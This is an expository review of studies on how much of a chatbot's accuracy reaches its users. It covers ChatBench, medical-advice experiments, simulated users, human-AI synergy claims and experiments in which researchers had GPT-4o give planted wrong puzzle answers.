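Chang and colleagues also point out that the user's first message was not a near-exact rephrasing of the question in 69% of the GPT-4o failures and 58% of the Llama ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because up to 66% of all conversations, including successful ones, may have begun the same way. Loose wording was therefore not necessarily much more common among the failures. The 50 correct solo attempts are better evidence. If GPT-4o always answers the full question correctly on its own but gives a user a wrong answer or none, the most likely cause is what the user typed.

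The 36% of cases in which GPT-4o gave the right answer and the user still got the question wrong come to about 110 conversations, or 4% of all those with GPT-4o. In these cases, the error arose when the user decided on an answer, and many of these users probably relied too little on GPT-4o's advice. Chang and colleagues suggest that such users may have thought they already knew the answer or may not have been trying.

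A moderate loss of accuracy in the conversation would be enough to produce the results. The hypothetical user from the previous section scored 81% with advice as accurate as GPT-4o alone. To score 75%, the average for GPT-4o's real users, that user would need advice that was right about 75% of the time. The calculation doesn't show that this ten-point drop in the accuracy of the advice actually caused the results, because nobody has measured how often the real participants adopted correct advice or resisted wrong advice.

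### What users gained from the chatbots

In the answer-first design, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Someone who would get 57 out of 100 questions right alone would therefore gain about 23 right answers and lose about six.

The chatbot seems to have been responsible for most of the corrections, although some people might have corrected themselves on a second look. No comparison group answered twice without a chatbot to test this. But in an earlier pilot with 60 people, 63 of the 66 changes from a wrong answer to a right one matched the model's answer.

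Both percentages include questions regardless of whether the advice was correct, so they don't measure how often people adopted correct advice or resisted wrong advice. If users received wrong advice on 10% of the questions they had answered correctly, losing 10% of their right answers means that they followed the wrong advice every time. If they received it on 40% of those questions, they followed it only a quarter of the time. Chang and colleagues do not report separate rates for following correct and wrong advice, so the low share of spoiled answers is not evidence that people were good at spotting wrong advice.

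Users also sometimes correctly answered questions that their model got right in fewer than 10% of its solo attempts. In nearly half of these cases (49% with GPT-4o, 43% with Llama), the model had given the user the right answer, so the way the user asked seems to have helped the model. In around 10% of the cases, the model began with a wrong answer or none and reached the right one later.

In other cases the chatbot's last answer was wrong and the user chose the right option anyway. Users did this much more often with Llama than with GPT-4o, which helps explain why Llama's users could score higher than Llama itself. Users don't always need insight into the chatbot's mistakes to do this, since a person who already knows the answer can ignore the chatbot, and one who distrusts it and guesses among the other three options will be right a third of the time.

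Participants were more confident about moral scenarios than about any other subject, and in the Llama group they were far better at them than the model. Consulting it could do them little harm as long as they mostly kept their own answers. Within each subject, people who felt more confident were also more often right, so their confidence was some guide to when to keep an answer. It was less useful for comparing subjects, because people who were "very confident" about a physics question did slightly worse than people who were "somewhat confident" about one in elementary maths.

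### Would copying and pasting have prevented the loss?

Chang and colleagues stopped participants from copying the text of a question, to make it harder to use outside tools such as ChatGPT and to prevent trivial conversations in which people pasted the question and copied the reply. Anyone who wanted to give the chatbot the full question therefore had to retype it, including all four options. With ten cents at stake, many people would rather shorten it, so some of the accuracy lost in the conversation may be due to this restriction.

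Chang and colleagues reply that they wanted to imitate someone with a question in mind, who usually has no text to paste. They add that free-text testing already shows what would happen if users pasted the question, because it sends the model exactly that text.

The reply is only partly convincing. Free-text testing shows what advice people would receive after pasting a question, but not whether they would adopt it. People with a question of their own also know what they want to find out but, unlike the participants, haven't read a precise version of it with four possible answers. The accuracy lost through people's wording is most relevant when they must describe a problem themselves, such as a fault in a car or an argument with a landlord. For homework and other questions they can paste, the ten-point shortfall with GPT-4o is probably too high an estimate of the loss.

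In a later experiment that allowed pasting, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026, *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*) had 112 people answer nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Each person had a chatbot running on a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion weights. The middle one was Llama-3.1-8b, which *ChatBench* also used. For each message, the software searched the manual for the five most relevant passages and gave them to the model. Participants could also read the manual themselves.

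The most common strategy was to paste the question into the chatbot. If this did not work, people split the question into parts or gave the chatbot more context, often a passage they had found in the manual. With all three models, users scored significantly higher than the same system did when given the original question once. Users of the smallest model scored lower than the others, but scores did not differ significantly between users of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models.

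This suggests that the gap between models can shrink even when people are free to paste. Froma and colleagues conclude that working with people closed the gap between the two larger models, but with only 37 and 38 people in those groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Unlike Chang and colleagues' participants, theirs could also check the chatbot against the manual. They used the manual, alone or with the chatbot, for about a third of the questions.

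Pasting did not prevent every misunderstanding. One question was how long it takes to turn a plane around in the air at the standard rate. The chatbot often gave the time for a full 360-degree circle, but turning around takes only 180 degrees. Many participants did not notice the difference, even when the reply mentioned 360 degrees, and submitted the wrong time.

The *ChatBench* participants also had to consult the chatbot on every question, whereas in ordinary life they might have skipped it for the easy ones. Another weakness is that GPT-4o, which classified the conversations, had access to both the correct answer and the user's choice, which could have influenced how it classified ambiguous replies. This would affect the split between right, wrong and unclear advice, but not the accuracy figures in the table.

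The bonus for correct answers seems to have mattered less. It raised accuracy by about three points in the pilots, so the results would probably have been similar without it.

### Medical advice for the public

Much more accuracy was lost when people had to describe symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that they were the patient in written medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they considered relevant to their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios, which covered fairly common conditions, and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

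Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses, with at most two per person.

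When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those of the chatbot users. If a third of a chatbot's users succeeded, the control group's success rate would be about 47%.

The models did worse at choosing the right course of action, succeeding in 56.3% of cases. Participants were right about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those who used a model and the control group. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

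Because Bean and colleagues recorded what the models told people, one can follow the loss through the conversation and the decision:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names one when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
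| The participant names one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 points in the conversation and by at least another 34 when users made their decision. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, though the differences between models in conversation are within the margin of error.

The researchers read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario, for example, did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

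Leaving out a small detail could greatly change a model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The models also made mistakes of their own. In one conversation, a model advised a participant in Britain to call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

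The loss at the decision stage is larger than in *ChatBench* partly because Bean and colleagues counted a model as successful if it mentioned any relevant condition, even alongside wrong ones. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants then listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants' own judgement added little. Listing a condition among several is much weaker advice than recommending one, and many participants had no good way to tell which suggestion fitted.

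Some people explained their choice by how the chatbot came across. One wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. This is a sensible check, but it makes the first suggestions worse.

The results do not contradict the gains in *ChatBench*, because the two experiments compared chatbots with different alternatives. *ChatBench* compared people's answers with a chatbot to their answers without any help. The control group in the medical experiment could use the internet, and a health service's website is a strong alternative to a chatbot for everyday illnesses. Participants in the medical experiment were also playing a part, so they had to pick out the important symptoms from a page of text that deliberately included irrelevant details about the patient's life. Someone who is actually ill might describe the pain better,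 or might be too frightened to describe it well.

Users with some medical knowledge can do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. Medical students know which findings matter and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits, which should reduce the loss of accuracy in both the conversation and the decision. However, the two medical experiments differ in too many other ways to show that expertise explains the difference in results.

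### Testing with simulated users

Experiments with hundreds of paid participants are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to replace the participants with a program. Chang and colleagues built a user simulator, a language model given a question and told to act like a person seeking help with it. It writes a first message to the chatbot, reads the reply, then either writes again or submits an answer. They trained a version of GPT-4o on the real conversations about 237 of their questions and tested it on the other 159.

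Before this training, the simulator greatly overestimated how well users would do, because it did not make the mistakes people make. Its accuracy on each question had a correlation with real users' accuracy of 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Llama. Training raised these correlations to 0.63 and 0.65, respectively.

Free-text testing, which needs no simulated user, gave 0.49 and 0.61 on the same questions. So for Llama, the trained simulator was only slightly better than testing the model alone at predicting which questions users would get right. Its average error was also smaller, at 17 percentage points instead of 20, but 17 points is still large.

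Bean and colleagues had less success with a simulator that they did not train on human conversations. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. They also varied much less, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to that of real people.

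*Lost in Simulation (2026)* also concludes that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human users, after comparing them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who used a GPT-4o assistant to complete tasks. A simulator may still be useful for finding confusing questions cheaply. Before using one to estimate how much of a model's accuracy reaches people, researchers have to compare the simulator with human data, and those data were collected with older models.

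### Whether the results hold for current models

Bean and colleagues collected their data from August to October 2024, and the two *ChatBench* models date from the same year. A search up to early December 2026 found no repeat of either experiment with current models. More recent papers reuse the old conversations. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyses the *ChatBench* answers, and *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) has experts rate the communication in 12 of the medical conversations.

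Some studies have tested how newer models behave in conversation, but without measuring what users conclude. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated users who revealed a task bit by bit instead of all at once. The models' performance fell by 39% on average across six kinds of task, and models that went wrong early tended not to recover. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team later tested newer models and found somewhat smaller losses of 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on programming tasks.

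*ThReadMed-QA (2026)* used real questions instead of simulated ones. Its test set contains 238 conversations between patients and doctors on Reddit, and five models, including GPT-5, answered the patients' questions in order. By the third question, the models gave wrong answers about three times as often as at the start. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole increase.

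These results suggest that newer models still lose accuracy when people explain a problem piecemeal, but less than older models did. They don't show whether users are now more likely to adopt a right answer when a model gives them one. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users will benefit.

Chatbots might help patients more, even without knowing more, if they asked about important symptoms. Doctors ask because patients often don't know which symptoms are important, and Bean and colleagues argue that chatbots will need the same skill. A chatbot that asked whether the headache had come on suddenly might have sent both people with the brain bleed to hospital.

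## Whether a person and a chatbot together beat the chatbot alone

In *ChatBench*, people using GPT-4o scored about ten points below GPT-4o alone. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the same experiment and reported that people working with GPT-4o outperform it. The results differ mainly because the two teams used different scores for GPT-4o alone.

Suppose Ruth gets 60% of a test right alone and a chatbot gets 80%. If she scores 70% with its help, the chatbot has helped her, but she would have done better to copy its answers. If she scores 85%, the two together beat either one alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Ruth could achieve this just by choosing well between her own answer and the chatbot's. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 92% of the questions.

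The third claim is that the pair shows synergy, a gain from working together that neither the person's nor the model's own answers explain. For example, the pair might find the right answer after both started with a wrong one. A score above 92% would be strong evidence of synergy, but a pair that scores 70% can also show some if other mistakes offset the gain.

Researchers use the word "synergy" for all three. Riedl and Weidmann define it as a gain that the joint process produces, and they include the skill of deciding whose answer to adopt. However, the number they label "AI Synergy" is how much better people do with the chatbot than alone, and a person could also get that gain by copying the chatbot's answers.

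### What earlier experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the paper expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' g.

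On average, people working with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 on average when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When classifying bird pictures, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people got only 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

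Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This may be true, but the pattern can arise even if it isn't. By the earlier formula for joint accuracy, a user whose judgement stays the same can, with the model's advice, be more accurate than a weak model alone but less accurate than a strong one. This is because a better model makes fewer mistakes for the user to correct and gives more right answers that the user might reject.

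People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks with a fixed set of options, such as multiple-choice questions (−0.27). They did slightly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Few of the experiments could have involved a chatbot, because the search for studies ended seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

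People and AI can still improve on each other's judgements, despite the poor results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that a statistical combination of independent human and AI judgements reliably beats either alone. For example, in an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that mixed doctors and AI models did best because the two made different kinds of errors. A person using a chatbot has to combine the judgements in their head, and only 10 of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed had any participants who received feedback that could have taught them how.

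### Riedl and Weidmann's argument

Riedl and Weidmann think that conversation with a chatbot works differently. They argue as follows:

1. People do better with a chatbot than alone.
2. They do better even on questions that the chatbot cannot solve alone, so they are not just adopting its answers.
3. Some people are better than others at working with a chatbot, and this ability is distinct from the ability to solve problems alone.
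4. People who better understand what the chatbot knows work with it more successfully, which suggests that the gains come from the interaction.

Their data are 11,008 answers from 667 *ChatBench* participants. They analysed them with item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions they happened to get. In its simplest form,

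chance of a right answer = logistic(ability − difficulty)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. If a person's ability equals the question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%.

Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities and each question two difficulties:

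- alone: logistic(θ − β)
- with a chatbot: logistic(κ − (β + γ))

Here θ is the person's solo ability, κ is their collaborative ability, β is the question's difficulty for people alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when they have a chatbot. If Ruth has a θ of 0 and a κ of 1.5, then on a question where β and γ are both 0, using the chatbot raises her chance of answering correctly from 50% to 82%. Most participants answered only three questions alone, so the method pulls each person's estimates towards the group average. The results therefore describe the group better than they describe any one person.

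On average, people gained 16 percentage points with Llama and 24 with GPT-4o compared with working alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o helped more.

To test whether people were just copying the chatbot's answers, Riedl and Weidmann separated the questions each model usually solved alone from those it did not. People gained 1.40 units on the questions the model could solve, enough to raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 80%. On the others they still gained 0.80 units, enough to raise it to 69%. People who gained more on one set also tended to gain more on the other (correlation 0.80). Riedl and Weidmann take this as evidence of a general skill that includes drawing out good answers and checking them for errors.

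Solo and collaborative ability correlated at only 0.34, so the best solo performers were likely, but not certain, to be the best with a chatbot. The correlation was 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone, which measures solo ability more precisely. Even in this group, solo ability explained less than half of the variation in collaborative ability.

People with low solo ability gained the most. Riedl and Weidmann report that the chatbot narrowed the skill gap by 59%, but this is the fall in the variance of ability, from 1.39 to 0.58. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is closer to what most people mean by a gap and fell by about 35%. The narrowing also comes partly from the test, because people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

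### Two ways to score the chatbot alone

Riedl and Weidmann report an accuracy of 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. These figures match the results of one of Chang and colleagues' letter-only tests, in which the model is given five solved examples and must answer with only an option letter. The table compares the results of that test with those of free-text testing and with the scores of people in the direct-to-AI design. Except for the number of questions, all figures are percentages of correct answers.

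| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o, letter-only | GPT-4o, free-text | GPT-4o's users | Llama, letter-only | Llama, free-text | Llama's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 95 | 74 | 99 | 92 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school maths | 95 | 49 | 85 | 70 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | 38 | 44 | 73 | 52 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 84 | 96 | 97 | 84 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 84 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |
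| All questions | 396 | 71 | 87 | 78 | 39 | 64 | 69 |

The bottom row weights each subject by its number of questions. For GPT-4o's letter-only score, the calculation is

(95 × 74 + 95 × 49 + 38 × 44 + 84 × 96 + 84 × 80) / 396 = 71.1

The averages in the previous section differ slightly because they weight the five subjects equally. Without the solved examples, the letter-only scores would be 68% and 42%, so the figures of 71% and 39% almost certainly come from the version with examples.

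A letter-only test stops the model from writing out its working, which is a severe handicap in maths. The participants talked to a chatbot that could write freely, so free-text testing is the fair baseline. Free-text scores were also closer to users' accuracy, differing from it by 10 points on average across the ten combinations of model and subject, compared with 21 points for letter-only scores.

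On the free-text baseline, GPT-4o alone scores about nine points higher than its users, instead of seven points lower. Llama alone got 64% right on that baseline, although Riedl and Weidmann describe it as worse than the typical person working alone, who got 55.5% right.

Llama's users still scored about five points above Llama, and well above people working alone. This is complementary performance, though the five points barely exceed the margin of error. It also takes little skill to achieve. People alone got 79% of the moral scenarios right, while Llama beat them in maths and physics. Someone who answered the moral questions alone and copied Llama on everything else would have scored about 70%, the same as the direct-to-AI users. People in the answer-first design did slightly better, at 73%.

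### Gains on questions the chatbot could not solve

The choice of baseline also affects the argument that people were not just copying. According to the paper's appendices, a question counts as one the AI cannot solve if the model gets it right in no more than half of its letter-only attempts. The same model can easily answer many of these questions when it can write out its working. GPT-4o got 31% of answers wrong in the letter-only test and 9% with free text, excluding moral scenarios.

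For example, a participant might ask GPT-4o an elementary maths question that it usually gets wrong when it can answer only with the letter of an option. In conversation, GPT-4o works through the steps and reaches the right answer, and the participant copies it. In the analysis, this counts as a success on a question the AI could not solve. The gain of 0.80 units on such questions may therefore come largely from copying. So may the correlation of 0.80 between the two sets of questions, because people who copy right answers would do well on both.

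Another test in the appendices uses the answer-first design and covers 1,395 cases in which either the person or the model was right, but not both. Riedl and Weidmann estimated r + s by adding the share of right first answers that people kept to the share of wrong ones that they corrected. The sum is 1 for people who switch without regard to who is right, and it was 1.47 for the participants.

This would be good evidence of judgement if it used the advice people actually received. But the analysis again treats the model as wrong on every question it usually fails in the letter-only test. Suppose someone copies every reply and starts with the right answer on 20 of those questions. If the chatbot answers 15 of them correctly in conversation, the copier ends up right on 15 and appears to have resisted wrong advice 75% of the time. If the copier also corrects nearly all their wrong answers on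 the questions the model can solve, the sum comes to about 1.75, although they used no judgement. Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for treating each question as simply solvable or unsolvable, which lowers the sum only to about 1.45, but the adjusted figure still relies on the letter-only results.

The best evidence for synergy comes from the only one of their analyses that uses free-text accuracy. It covers cases where the person and the model would both probably have been wrong alone. In these cases, the pairs scored 4.6 points higher (uncertainty range 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by always taking the answer of whichever was more likely to be right. Conversation therefore seems to help somewhat on hard questions.

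Choosing well between two answers could still account for those 4.6 points. Pairs would have to exceed the perfect-choice limit to rule that out, and Riedl and Weidmann report this only for people with high collaborative ability, who exceeded it by 7.0 points (range 0.2 to 13.5). The analysis defines these people by how well they did with a chatbot, so their high scores are unsurprising. The comparison also covers only questions that were hard for both the person and the chatbot. Overall, GPT-4o's users still scored below GPT-4o.

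In some *ChatBench* conversations, a chatbot gave users a right answer that it rarely reached alone, which may also be synergy. But Chang and colleagues chose these conversations because they ended well, so the examples do not show how often this happens, and some may have been lucky attempts.

### Which conclusions survive

The gains of 16 and 24 points compare people with a chatbot to people without one, so they do not depend on how well the model does alone. Neither do the findings of two separate abilities and a narrower skill gap. Users of the two models still end up closer together than the models themselves, but the gap shrinks from 23 points to 9 in the direct-to-AI design, whereas Riedl and Weidmann report that it shrinks from 32 to about 6.

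The evidence does not support the claim that people using GPT-4o do better than GPT-4o alone, or the claim that Llama does worse than a typical person but still improves people's answers. The evidence that people gain much more from a chatbot than they could by copying its answers is also weak, except for a modest gain on questions that were hard for both people and the chatbot.

People do differ in how well they work with a chatbot, but this collaborative ability may consist of fairly ordinary things. Someone who types in the whole question and accepts the reply would have a high collaborative ability with GPT-4o. Riedl and Weidmann found that most of the differences between people remained after accounting for how well the model does on each question. Those differences could still come partly from copying, because some people copy more than others, and some word their questions better.

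Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o turns a right answer into a wrong one on 8.6% of questions, and that most of this harm happens despite correct advice. However, they inferred what GPT-4o told each user from how it does on the question alone, without checking its actual replies. Some users counted as harmed despite correct advice may therefore have received a wrong reply or no clear one.

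### Comparison with one-way advice

To check whether their method would find synergy everywhere, Riedl and Weidmann applied it to data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), where people received advice but could not reply to it. Of the 1,621 participants, 283 worked alone. The rest saw an AI's answer, its confidence and an explanation before they responded. They judged whether 50 book reviews or 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the law-school test mentioned earlier.

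| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Perfect choice between the two | 96.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Effect of the AI where it was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Effect of the AI where it was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

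People with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, but they gained only where the AI was right. On all 23 questions it got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it. The pairs came out ahead overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. On the book reviews, they gained 6.3 points on the 84% of questions the AI got right and lost 10.9 on the other 16%, for an overall gain of about 3.5 points.

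The pairs achieved between 21% and 38% of the improvement over the better partner alone that perfect choices would have given them. On the law-school test, even their advantage over the AI may not hold for other questions. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the 20 questions as a sample from a larger pool, that advantage ranged from −2.1 to 9.9 points. The advantage over the AI did hold up for both kinds of review, though.

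Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation lets people gain where the AI fails, while one-way advice only makes them follow its mistakes. But the two analyses define failure differently, which alone could produce this contrast even if people handle both kinds of advice the same way. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, participants saw a wrong answer on each of the 23 questions. In *ChatBench*, the chatbot may well have given the right answer to a question it had failed in the letter-only test.

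Moral scenarios with Llama offer a fairer comparison, since Llama failed about half of them even with free text. People scored five to seven points lower after talking to Llama than alone. The drop could be due to chance, but it matches the direction of the losses from one-way advice. To settle this, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answers with and without the chance to question those answers.

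### Knowing what the chatbot knows

Riedl and Weidmann suspected that good collaborators have a better theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else knows and intends. In human teams, theory of mind predicts how well people work together. A user who applies it to a chatbot would realise, for example, that the chatbot has not seen the answer options.

GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, rated the messages people wrote about each question from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind. These signs included giving background, asking whether the chatbot could be wrong and correcting a misunderstanding. Writing "answer this question" without including the question lowered the rating. People with higher ratings had more collaborative ability, but the ratings did not clearly predict how well they did alone. The chatbot's replies were also better when a user's rating was above that user's own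 average, so some people having more experience with chatbots does not fully explain the link.

The link is weak, however. The ratings correlated at 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that solo ability does not predict, so they account for about 5% of its variation. They may also measure good question-writing rather than an understanding of the chatbot's knowledge, since a complete question gets a better reply whatever the person was thinking. Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for the length, spelling and reading level of the messages, but acknowledge that they cannot show that theory of mind causes the better results.

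They suggest that developers train models to respond to what users know and think, instead of only making them more accurate. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tried existing ways of doing this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b. None significantly improved overall accuracy in *ChatBench* conversations with simulated users. Real people might benefit more, but this result does not support the suggestion.

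### Who gains most

People's knowledge of their own ability may matter as much as their knowledge of the chatbot's. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026) describes an experiment in which 732 people looked at 160 photographs and estimated the chance that the person in each was over 21. For half of the photographs, a randomly chosen group also saw an AI's estimate. The researchers told this group that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

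The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. But 68% of the people who had its help scored lower than they would have by always following it. The AI alone would have ranked in the top 6% of participants.

Caplin and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and their accuracy when working alone. Someone who is 75% confident on average and right 65% of the time has a gap of ten points. Almost 80% of participants were overconfident. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more from the AI. People with low ability who knew their ability was low gained the most, nearly ten points.

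Overconfident people did relatively badly on photographs where the AI was right, which suggests that they overrode good advice, while underconfident people did relatively badly where it was wrong.

The AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker participants (those at the 75th and 25th percentiles) by 34%. Caplin and colleagues project that it would have narrowed by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated about their own ability, because the weakest participants also tended to misjudge themselves the most. The experiment did not test whether training people to judge their own ability better would help.

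*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found the same pattern, with much smaller effects, among 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays. The AI raised their average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Less accurate radiologists gained more, and among equally accurate radiologists, those with better calibration gained more. The calibration result was less secure, losing statistical significance under some other reasonable ways of measuring it.

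In both experiments the AI gave a probability, so participants could compare its confidence with their own on each case. For the photographs, Caplin and colleagues had made sure the probabilities were accurate. Chatbot users rarely get such a number, so even those who know their own ability well have to judge from the reply itself whether the chatbot is likely to be right.

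## When people follow wrong answers

A chatbot's mistakes are hard to predict, so researchers studying how people respond to wrong advice usually arrange for the chatbot to give it. They secretly instruct the chatbot to answer wrongly, or they choose questions it is likely to get wrong.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that is secretly wrong

For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) registered their hypotheses and then ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10.

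In the first experiment, 121 people worked on the puzzles alone. Another 238 had GPT-4o in a chat window next to each puzzle and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. It answered questions about anything else as usual.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was instructed to give right answers and 31.5% when it was instructed to give wrong ones. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

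The scores of 71.0% and 31.5% include puzzles on which the participant never opened the chat, so they understate the effect of the advice on people who opened it. We can calculate from these figures that participants who left the chat closed were right about 45% of the time, much like the group without a chatbot. Those who opened it would therefore probably have done about as well without it, but they were right 93% of the time with correct advice and at most 20% of the time with wrong advice.

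The follow rate of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. The wrong advice was always the answer that people tend to reach by mistake, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many participants who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have given it anyway. We don't know how many, because Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for an answer before they saw the advice. If those who opened the chat would have been right 46% of the time alone, their adoption of correct advice was about 0.87 and their resistance to wrong advice was at most 0.44, meaning that they kept fewer than half of the right answers they would otherwise have given.

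After the puzzles, participants rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. The average was 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it, a difference of 11.7 points. Accuracy differed by only about five points, with chatbot users getting 51% right across both kinds of advice. People who happened to receive more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

### Time limits, rewards and personality

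In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit did not increase reliance on the chatbot, although Shaw and Nave had expected it to. People with the limit opened the chat on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without it. Once they had opened it, they followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6%. The limit did lower accuracy, from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others.

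The time limit mainly made it harder to find a better answer. When the advice was wrong, people with the limit rejected it and solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without a limit. Correct advice made up for the lack of time. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with 30 seconds solved 71.3% of puzzles when the advice was correct, far more than people with unlimited time solved on their own.

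In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and received feedback after every puzzle. The table compares the percentages of right answers in this experiment and the first.

| | Alone | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
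| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

People who had opened the chat rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time with the reward and feedback, compared with 20.0% without them. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had not just become warier of the chatbot. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce uncritical reliance but don't eliminate it.

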